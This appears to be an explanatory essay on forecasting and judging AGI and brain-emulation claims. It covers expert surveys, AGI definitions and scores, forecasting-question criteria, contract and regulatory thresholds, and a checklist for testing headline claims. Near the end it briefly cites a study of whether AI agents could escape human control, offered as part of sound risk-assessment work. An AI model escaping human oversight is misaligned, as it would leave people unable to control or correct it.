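Even the format of the answer affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey, half the respondents named the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and the others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines that do every task, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years with one format and 34 years with the other.

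A larger survey wouldn't solve this. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ because they read the same papers and answer the same question. The variance of the average of n experts is

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, the average forecast of even a million experts has a typical error 71% as large as one expert's. A large survey therefore gives a precise estimate of what researchers think, but not necessarily of when something will happen.

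### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with "superforecasters", who did well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

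LEAP's wording is stricter than that of a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), in which machines only had to beat the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. It is looser on cost than Grace and colleagues' wording, which required machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's may cost five times as much.

The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The institute's heading speaks of a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which sounds like even odds. But the date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is about

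0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The same answers give about 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This is approximate because the two figures are medians of separate answers. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Technically, the panel was forecasting its own future opinion, because the question resolves when more than half its members agree that AGI exists. A panel can deal with cases the definition doesn't cover, but its members may disagree about the evidence or gradually change what they mean by "AGI".

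An earlier LEAP result shows that such questions are easy to misread. In 2025, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world best matched a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that a panelist who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and one who is 51% sure would both answer 30%. The institute corrected its report.

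Some forecasts from these surveys can already be checked. They were too slow in several striking cases:

- In 2023, researchers thought AI would need 27 years to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.
- In 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the top of its hardest tier in 2026.
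- The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

People notice surprises more than forecasts that come true, so this list makes the record look worse than it is. All three cases also involve tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks. The cases are a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel's date, but not to shorten the panel's timeline by the same factor.

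### Definitions and their proxies

Each definition of AGI replaces "human level" with something that people can, in principle, measure. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed levels based on percentiles. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists them: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system better than everyone. Systems from around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below "Competent". Placing a system at a percentile requires human scores on the same tasks, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on these levels, says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people.

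*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) uses a different proxy. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human tests to score AI on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results.

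| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (AGI = 100) | 27 | 57 |

An advantage of this scheme, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance. A developer can't drop the ones its model is bad at without openly changing the definition. But the definition doesn't settle whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step.

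The total is easy to misread as a distance. GPT-5 was not 57% of the way to AGI in any ordinary sense, since it scored zero for storing long-term memories and nobody knows how hard the remaining points are to get. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. It proposes a family of averages,

Sₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p),

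where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and from p = 0 downwards a single zero makes the whole score zero. Combining the results for p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 only 24%, according to a post on the method, *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The objection concerns partial scores. A system can reach 100 only by getting full marks for everything, whichever average is used.

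Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They relied on a range of achievements instead of a score. Examples quoted in Briefly's piece of the same title include gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. This breadth is good evidence that a system isn't narrow, but weaker evidence that it has reached human level, because a list of successes leaves out failures. The Turing test result also depended on giving the model a character to play.

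A reply titled *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to treating intelligence as one thing. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in *Nature* may be yes in one sense and no in another. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, answers no on the most prominent definitions, because current AI is superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. On Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, a commenter was less optimistic than Chen and colleagues and more interested in mechanism. Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular method by changing its internal states and checking whether its answers change as they would if it did, much as Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons.

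The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it would remain if everyone accepted the same facts. GPT-6 Astra illustrates this.

| What the definition requires | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| To be effective in one field under close supervision | Yes, according to the consultancy that wrote it |
| To match the median skilled adult on most tasks | It depends on which tasks count |
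| To acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently | Only shown for puzzle games |
| To match a well-educated adult in ten abilities | No score on the project's page in August 2026 |
| To beat a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | No |

The first definition comes from Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026). Forrester had published the definition 13 months earlier, so the company can't reasonably be accused of adjusting it to fit Astra. But the standard is so low that meeting it is weak evidence that AI can replace people.

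The definition about acquiring skills comes from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the provider's adapter, used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. It had said when it launched the test that saturating it would not be proof of AGI, so its refusal is more credible than if it had added that condition afterwards.

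Astra fails the last definition, LEAP's, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back Astra's work on every task in its test. The definition covers every non-physical occupation, so one clear exception is enough for Astra to fail it.

### A forecasting question, criterion by criterion

Forecasting sites try to avoid arguments about definitions by listing tests. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single system that can do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person.

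| Criterion | How far AI has got | What aged badly |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute text test in 2025 | The contest last ran in 2019 |
| Score 90% on Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to | GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a large set in 2023 | Old questions have been online for years |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 got 700 points in 2023, when given the text. In 2016, 600 was enough | The system may have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training |
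| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | By 2019 a specialized program had finished the first level, after far more play | Developers moved on to other games |

The SAT criterion's limit on practice exams was a reasonable way to rule out memorization in 2020. Developers now train models on much of the public internet, which contains many more than ten SAT exams, and they don't publish their training data. A model that solves research problems could therefore fail this school-level criterion, or nobody could prove that it passed. The criterion was also never "easily completable" by a typical person, since about three quarters of the students who take the exam score at or below the required level.

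The video game criterion is hard because the same system has to do all four things, so a program built only for the game doesn't count. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current model might manage the game, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, and this one needs quick reactions.

Most of the dispute over resolution concerned the Turing test. Some forecasters thought existing systems had already met the criterion. Others replied that a judge could identify a commercial chatbot by asking it to break its terms of service, which it would refuse to do. The site's administrators looked at transcripts of old Loebner contests, in which judges had asked Winograd questions, to decide how hard the test should be. Jones and Bergen's judges had five minutes and no special training, so whether their result counts depends on that decision.

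The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had only five forecasters, and their median forecast was July 2031. It closed in March 2025 and resolved as "Ambiguous". A criterion that depends on an institution can fail if the institution disappears, regardless of what AI can do.

The site's stronger question on general AI replaces the contest with a two-hour test. According to a copy of the question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, judges must try to catch the system out, and both sides can send images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware. This makes the date partly a forecast about robotics, because an AI that could do all office work would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car.

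The community's estimate for the stronger question was June 2033 in October 2025 and September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored the following March. By December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave 15 April 2030, more than three years earlier than the estimate 14 months before. The LEAP experts' median is still 20 years later, at 2050, but the two groups are answering different questions, so it would be a mistake to average the two dates and call the result the experts' view.

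### Forecasts of brain emulation

Specialists have estimated that emulating a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish is three to eight years away, or roughly 2028 to 2033 if counted from late 2025. Eon Systems has promised to emulate a mouse within two years. That deadline is March 2028, counting from the company's announcement of its virtual fly.

Whether the fly counts as a success depends on the criterion. If the criterion is Andregg's "uploaded", success came in March 2026, before any date in the range. The fly doesn't meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, because the brain model inside Eon's fly can't learn and has no neuromodulators.

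A forecast that covers both animals also hides the different obstacles to modelling each one. Biologists have the fly's connectome, so modellers mainly need the properties of its cells and synapses, and recordings to check the result. Biologists have better recordings of brain activity for the zebrafish larva than for the fly. Progress on one animal could be fast while work on the other stalls.

Two years looks very short for the mouse, even considering only the wiring. A whole mouse brain has nearly 600 times as many neurons as the largest piece of mouse cortex densely mapped so far. Eon could fill the gaps with statistical rules, as the team behind the Fugaku simulation did, and show a virtual mouse running through a maze on time. Whether that kept the promise would depend on what "a mouse" means, which could be a brain with a mouse's connections or just a body that moves like a mouse.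 The earlier case of a worm's brain in a fly's body is a good reason to settle the definition before seeing a video of the virtual mouse.

Modha's 2009 forecast of a near real-time simulation at human scale by 2019 had the same weakness. Judged by neuron count alone, IBM's 2012 test of a chip design would have met the forecast seven years early, even though the simulation ran far slower than real time.

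### When a verdict moves money

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract term responsible. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it got a licence to "pre-AGI technologies", so its commercial rights would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which leaves a court little to measure.

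OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial test for AGI, according to documents reported in December 2024. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for it. A company can earn that much from a narrow product, and competition can keep a very capable system from earning much.

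In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel did so or until 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to either company. The panel would still have needed a definition of AGI, and the companies did not publish a precise one.

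OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause is no longer in force. The quoted phrase makes this likely, but the contract is not public. If they are right, Brockman's remark just over four months later had no effect on what OpenAI owes Microsoft. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", a description that would have caused trouble when payments depended on AGI.

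Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold based on training computation rather than a comparison with human ability. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

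A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For a typical language model,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With twice as much text it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is above it. Lawmakers could hardly ask for a clearer rule, and unlike a benchmark score, the number doesn't depend on how hard the model tries.

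But the ability that a given number of training operations produces keeps changing. If algorithms improve threefold a year, roughly the rate in the retrospective on Cotra's biological anchors, after two years a developer can get the same ability with a ninth of the computing. A model equivalent to one at the threshold would then need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply to it. The count of training operations also excludes what people do with a finished model. For example, a different harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any further training.

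Like a saturated benchmark, the threshold also no longer separates the leading models. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and did useful work 40% of the time, together they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

Under the Act, the developer of a model above the computing threshold can argue that the model does not pose the risks in question. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold. In those cases officials have to judge what a model can do, and the computing figure is only part of the evidence.

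## Criteria for judging a headline claim

Eight questions cover most of what can go wrong with a headline claim. An official deciding what a model can do needs much the same questions as a reader who hears that someone has uploaded a fly's brain. Some come from published guidance and others from disputes, such as the one over IBM's simulation of a cat-scale brain network.

### Published guidance

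Most published advice concerns tests of AI. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start from the claim, not the test. A claim may concern something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from an algebra textbook, or a construct, which they can't measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. If an AI can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs, but a test that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrow one.

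Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by some of the same researchers, reduces this to asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

Bean and colleagues ended their review of 445 benchmarks with eight recommendations for people who make them:

- Define the ability, including what the definition leaves out.
- Measure that ability and nothing else.
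- Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused questions.
- Prepare for questions to leak into training data, for example by keeping some back.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its makers say that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues would measure how much each contributes. A model might also understand a problem but multiply incorrectly, so they would let it answer with an expression, such as 48 × 17, and have the scoring program calculate the result. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics problems. It is less clear how far its scores reflect logical reasoning.

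Few other guides focus on validity. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) drew on seven frameworks for the stages of an evaluation, and only the one by Bean and colleagues contributed specifically to construct validity.

There is no agreed standard for judging brain models yet. The Carboncopies Foundation called for one after Eon's announcement and is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge for that purpose. It holds that an emulation of a fly succeeds only if its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's, so a model that finished a maze faster than the fly might be a worse emulation. The foundation would check whether the model has a fly's internal compass, whether it changes state as a fly does, and whether it carries the memories or synapse strengths of one individual. A model that carries neither an individual's memories nor its synapse strengths is a generic model,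 not an upload.

### The eight questions

| Question | What counts as a pass | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim, and did the researchers make it? | It names a system, a reference and the respect in which they match, and the original paper goes as far as the headline | Salaudeen and colleagues; the check against the paper comes from the IBM and Eon disputes |
| Who or what is the reference? | A stated animal or group that suits the claim | The human-baseline checklist by Wei's team |
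| What did the researchers measure, and did they run it? | A result from a completed run, with its uncertainty | Bean and colleagues on uncertainty; the rest comes from the JUPITER projection |
| Why should the measure track the construct? | A stated reason, and agreement with other measures of the same construct | Bean and colleagues, Salaudeen and colleagues |
| Would the same result appear if the claim were false? | A control in which the result disappears | Carboncopies Foundation in part; the rest comes from the fly studies |
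| Were the conditions fair? | Equal information, tools and time, or a good reason for any difference | Wei's team and Firestone |
| Does the result hold on new tasks and outside the test? | Similar results on tasks nobody could have prepared for, and in real use | Bean and colleagues, Salaudeen and colleagues |
| Can others check it? | Outsiders have the data, code or proof they need | Carboncopies Foundation |

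The choice of criteria and the standards for passing them are a synthesis, and nobody has tested whether people who use them judge claims better. Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because passing seven other criteria can't make up for a result that a random network would also have produced.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that when a study measures the effect of AI on people's work, AI can raise scores by making answers more fluent or longer. A trial might then report better essays even though the participants' writing has not improved.

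The average score is usually not enough to check a benchmark result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish each question, the model's answer and the test conditions, because outsiders need these details to find faulty questions, shortcuts and leaks. Its archive, OpenEval, already holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models, so publishing this data is practical. If publishing the questions would let later models train on them, an independent tester could hold the data instead.

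### What a control is worth

The control question matters most when an impressive result could easily occur even if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. It is the fraction in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation about walking models.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of claims that a company has emulated an animal are true. Suppose also that a convincing video accompanies 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, because a trained body can make a poor brain model look good. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. Of 1,000 claims, 50 are true and 45 of those have a video. Of the 950 false claims, 570 have one. So 45 of the 615 claims with a video are true, or about 7%.

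Now suppose the company also has to show that the behaviour disappears when it shuffles the model's wiring. If 90% of true claims still pass but only 2% of false ones do, 45 true claims and 19 false ones remain, so the probability that a remaining claim is true is now 45/64, or about 70%. True claims pass no more often than before, so the control helps only by removing most of the false ones.

More evidence of the same kind adds less than it seems to. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 5% to about 75%. Ten videos of one virtual fly would raise it less, because the same walking controller produces the good gait in all of them. Two people can also agree about the evidence and still disagree about the claim if they start from different probabilities. Someone who starts at 50% will reach 60% after one video.

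### Four claims compared

The headlines to test are that IBM simulated a cat's brain, that Eon uploaded a fruit fly, that AI is better than physicians at diagnosis, and that AI does research mathematics at expert level.

| | Cat brain | Uploaded fly | Diagnosis | Research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers claim it? | No, Modha wrote "cat-scale" | The chief executive did, but the technical post was more cautious | Only for generalists | For solving problems, not for the whole job |
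| Reference | A cat's cortex | No single fly | Generalists working alone | Mathematicians who had tried the problems |
| Measure | Neurons and synapses, in a real run | None for the virtual fly's behaviour | Correct final diagnoses | Proofs and counterexamples |
| Does it track the construct? | No, it tracks computer memory | Hardly, since trained controllers do the walking | Yes for naming a disease, not for treating patients | Yes for solving problems, not for explaining them |
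| Controls | None reported | None for the virtual fly | Some, but models may have read the published cases | Strong where Lean checks the proof |
| Fair conditions | No comparison with a cat | No comparison with real flies | References allowed, but no colleagues | Yes, people had years or decades |
| New tasks, real use | No | No | New kinds of case, but no results from real patients | Yes |
| Can others check? | Partly | Only the brain model's code was public at the time | Partly | Yes for formal proofs |
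| Verdict | Fails | Fails | Holds in a narrower form | Holds for solving problems |

The evidence does support a statement in each case:

- In 2009 IBM ran a network of simplified neurons, with more cells than a cat's cortex and wiring partly based on cat data, at least 100 times slower than real time.
- Eon connected a simplified model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, and activity in the model helped select among a few behaviours that trained controllers carried out.
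- In simulated cases, Microsoft's system named the correct diagnosis far more often than generalists working alone, even when they had references.
- AI systems have solved research problems that had defeated specialists for decades, some of them with little or no human help.

One could make a stronger statement about Shiu's brain model alone, because his team tested it with shuffled wiring and in living flies.

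A short headline can be accurate. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) includes the two most important limits, "generalist" and "complex". *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) opens with the Korean for "better than a doctor" and mentions both limits only in the article. The article also reports that Microsoft will share its scoring code with researchers, which should let others repeat part of the test.

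The mathematics claim has improved under scrutiny. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presented solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI spent under $2,000 on each problem but did not say how many others it had spent that much on without success.

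OpenAI's October release disclosed how many problems its model was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 major open problems and that OpenAI published results on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the 4,000 problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. It published prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can check many of the proofs but can't repeat most of the work that led to them.

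A 6% success rate would be low on an exam, but nobody had solved these problems before. No mathematician has settled more than 200 major open problems across so many fields in one release. "Expert level" therefore understates the system's ability to find proofs, at least for problems of this kind.

Who did the work also matters. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that one AI agent working from one prompt produced almost all of the October results. By contrast, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, was working with Claude when he proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean on the same day. The proof is excellent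 evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, but it doesn't show what either would have done alone.

Mathematicians also do more than prove theorems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague tried to read the AI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". One reader's opinion of one paper is weak evidence about AI's writing in general, but a correct Lean proof doesn't make a paper intelligible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 results could do all sorts of new things with them.

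### Writing and resolving a forecasting question

Forecasters can avoid many disputes by answering the eight questions before they publish their own. "Will AI be better than doctors at diagnosis by 2029?" names no doctors and no test. A better version would be:

*Will a randomized trial published before 1 January 2029, with at least 1,000 real patients, find that an AI system named the correct diagnosis at least as often as hospital teams with their usual resources?*

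The detailed criteria should specify who decides which diagnosis was correct. Specialists could decide this from later medical records, without knowing whether the AI or a team had made the diagnosis. The criteria should also specify how much statistical uncertainty is acceptable, whether a person may help the AI, and what happens if two trials give conflicting results.

Even this version mixes two uncertainties, because it resolves as "no" if nobody runs the trial. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that somebody will run one, and a 70% chance that the AI will match the teams if they do. The forecast is then

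0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28.

A reader could take the 28% as doubt about the AI, when most of the doubt is about whether the trial will take place. Asking separately whether it will take place and what the result will be if it does would prevent this misreading.

Questions should be resolved using the original document rather than the announcement. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, and Kevin Weil, then a vice president, wrote that it had found solutions to unsolved Erdős problems. He later deleted the post, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that mathematicians had already published. Anyone who had resolved a question based on the post would have had to reverse the decision. A waiting period of a month would catch many such errors. In May 2026, OpenAI announced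 a real solution to an open Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, so the earlier error was no reason to dismiss the next claim without reading it.

If people still disagree, it helps to find out what they disagree about. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, separates debates about what a concept means from debates about how to measure it. Another trial might settle whether an AI names diseases more accurately than a hospital team, but the person who wrote the question has to decide in advance whether "diagnosis" includes noticing that a patient is frightened to mention a symptom.

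### Choosing a threshold for policy

A policymaker can't always wait until a claim is well established, and a claim too weak for a textbook may still justify a precaution. The decision depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, L the net loss from doing nothing if it is true, and C the cost of acting if it is false. Acting has the lower expected cost when

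p·L > (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(C + L).

If ignoring a true warning would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, officials should act once the probability p that the warning is true exceeds 10%. If it would do 99 times as much harm, they should act at 1%. The video in the earlier example raised p from 5% to 7%, which changes neither decision. The control raised it to 70%, which would change the first. Officials can use these thresholds to decide which studies to fund, because a study is most useful when its result could move p across the threshold.

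In practice, L and C are usually guesses, and people with a stake in the outcome will guess differently. Writing the guesses down at least shows whether two officials disagree about the evidence or about the costs.

The harm from misjudging a claim depends on how the claim will be used. If a hospital wrongly accepts that AI can replace its doctors, patients may get the wrong treatment, and if it wrongly rejects the claim, they miss out on better diagnoses. While Microsoft's study with real patients continues, a hospital can reduce the risk of wrong treatment by letting doctors use the system as a second opinion and recording how often it is right. The hospital would need far better evidence to let the AI work alone.

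When a claim concerns a dangerous ability, wrongly ignoring it is riskier than wrongly acting on it. Extra testing, better security and incident reports waste fairly little if the warning turns out to be false, so they need less evidence than a ban. It would also be unreasonable for officials to demand evidence that nobody can yet produce, because that would amount to deciding not to act. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to studies of whether AI agents could escape human control, but leaves out the check against an accepted standard measure because no such measure exists.

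So far, the main harm from believing false claims about brain emulation has been wasted money and lost trust. The Carboncopies Foundation compares Eon's publicity with the 1989 announcement of cold fusion, which left that field with a lasting stigma. Wrongly rejecting a true claim would mostly delay research. That error would be more serious if the emulated animal could suffer, and avoiding painful stimuli would then be a sensible precaution that takes almost no effort.

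A threshold on a test score also has to allow for errors in the test. Suppose officials worry about models that can do 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, and better tools often add 20 percentage points to a model's score. A rule that takes effect at 80% on the basic test would then apply too late, and 60% would be safer. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that even a perfect measurement can support a bad decision if the threshold doesn't fit the consequences of a wrong classification.

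Caban proposes that the people or programs scoring a test should agree more closely when more depends on the result. He measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. He would accept 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.70 for scoring safety risks, but require 0.80 when a score decides whether a company may release a system. This is a sensible standard for certifying that a system is safe. But low agreement shouldn't be a reason to ignore a warning, because when scorers disagree, the danger could also be greater than the average score suggests.

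### Moving goalposts and gamed tests

Some people will object that criteria like these move the goalposts. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply reliably. In mid-2025, AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and 16 months later it settled the Riemann hypothesis. A critic who called each of these the real test, then dismissed it once AI passed, would be moving the goalposts.

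The remedy is to write down the criterion before seeing the result and stick to it afterwards. Anyone who said in 2025 that AI would have to solve a famous open problem to show that it could contribute to original mathematics should now agree that it can. The ARC Prize Foundation stuck to its earlier criterion when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI.

A broader claim needs more evidence, so asking for it is not moving the goalposts. The 2025 Olympiad medal was real, and it still counts as evidence of skill at Olympiad problems. It did not show that AI could do a research mathematician's whole job, and people who asked for further evidence of that were not discounting the medal.

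People who make claims can change the criteria for success too, as Andregg did when he said that uploading comes in levels. Claims that AI can't do something must meet the same standard as claims that it can. A critic who gives a model poor instructions and no tools has not tested it fairly.

Sometimes a test has to change, as FrontierMath did when its makers found wrong answers in the key. A test's makers can change it fairly if they publish the reason, rescore earlier systems under the new rules and keep the old results available. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends recording who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, and who may revise the threshold. A company can profit from its definition of AGI without the definition being wrong, but someone else should decide whether the company has met it.

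The opposite objection is that developers will learn to pass any test that stays the same. Bean and colleagues explain that this can happen without cheating. Many teams trying to raise their scores on one benchmark keep the methods that happen to suit it, so the scores rise faster than the ability. Tests can also stay in use after they stop being informative. By 2023, a popular test of offensive language could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but researchers were still using it widely after 2024. A law that relied on that test would also have been using an uninformative measure.

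Both objections are much weaker if the definition stays fixed and the questions change. First Proof works this way, with new research problems for each round. The drawback is that experts have to write the problems and mark the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the February round, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Regulators could save effort by using a fixed test for routine checks and paying for new questions only when a model comes near the threshold.

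Some achievements are hard to fake because passing the test is the achievement itself. For example, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still a proof even if it was produced to make a model look good at mathematics. But developers can choose easy problems, since some remain unsolved only because few people have tried them. As a partial safeguard, Epoch AI uses mathematicians' opinions to sort its unsolved problems into tiers of significance before anyone knows which ones AI will solve (*About FrontierMath*).
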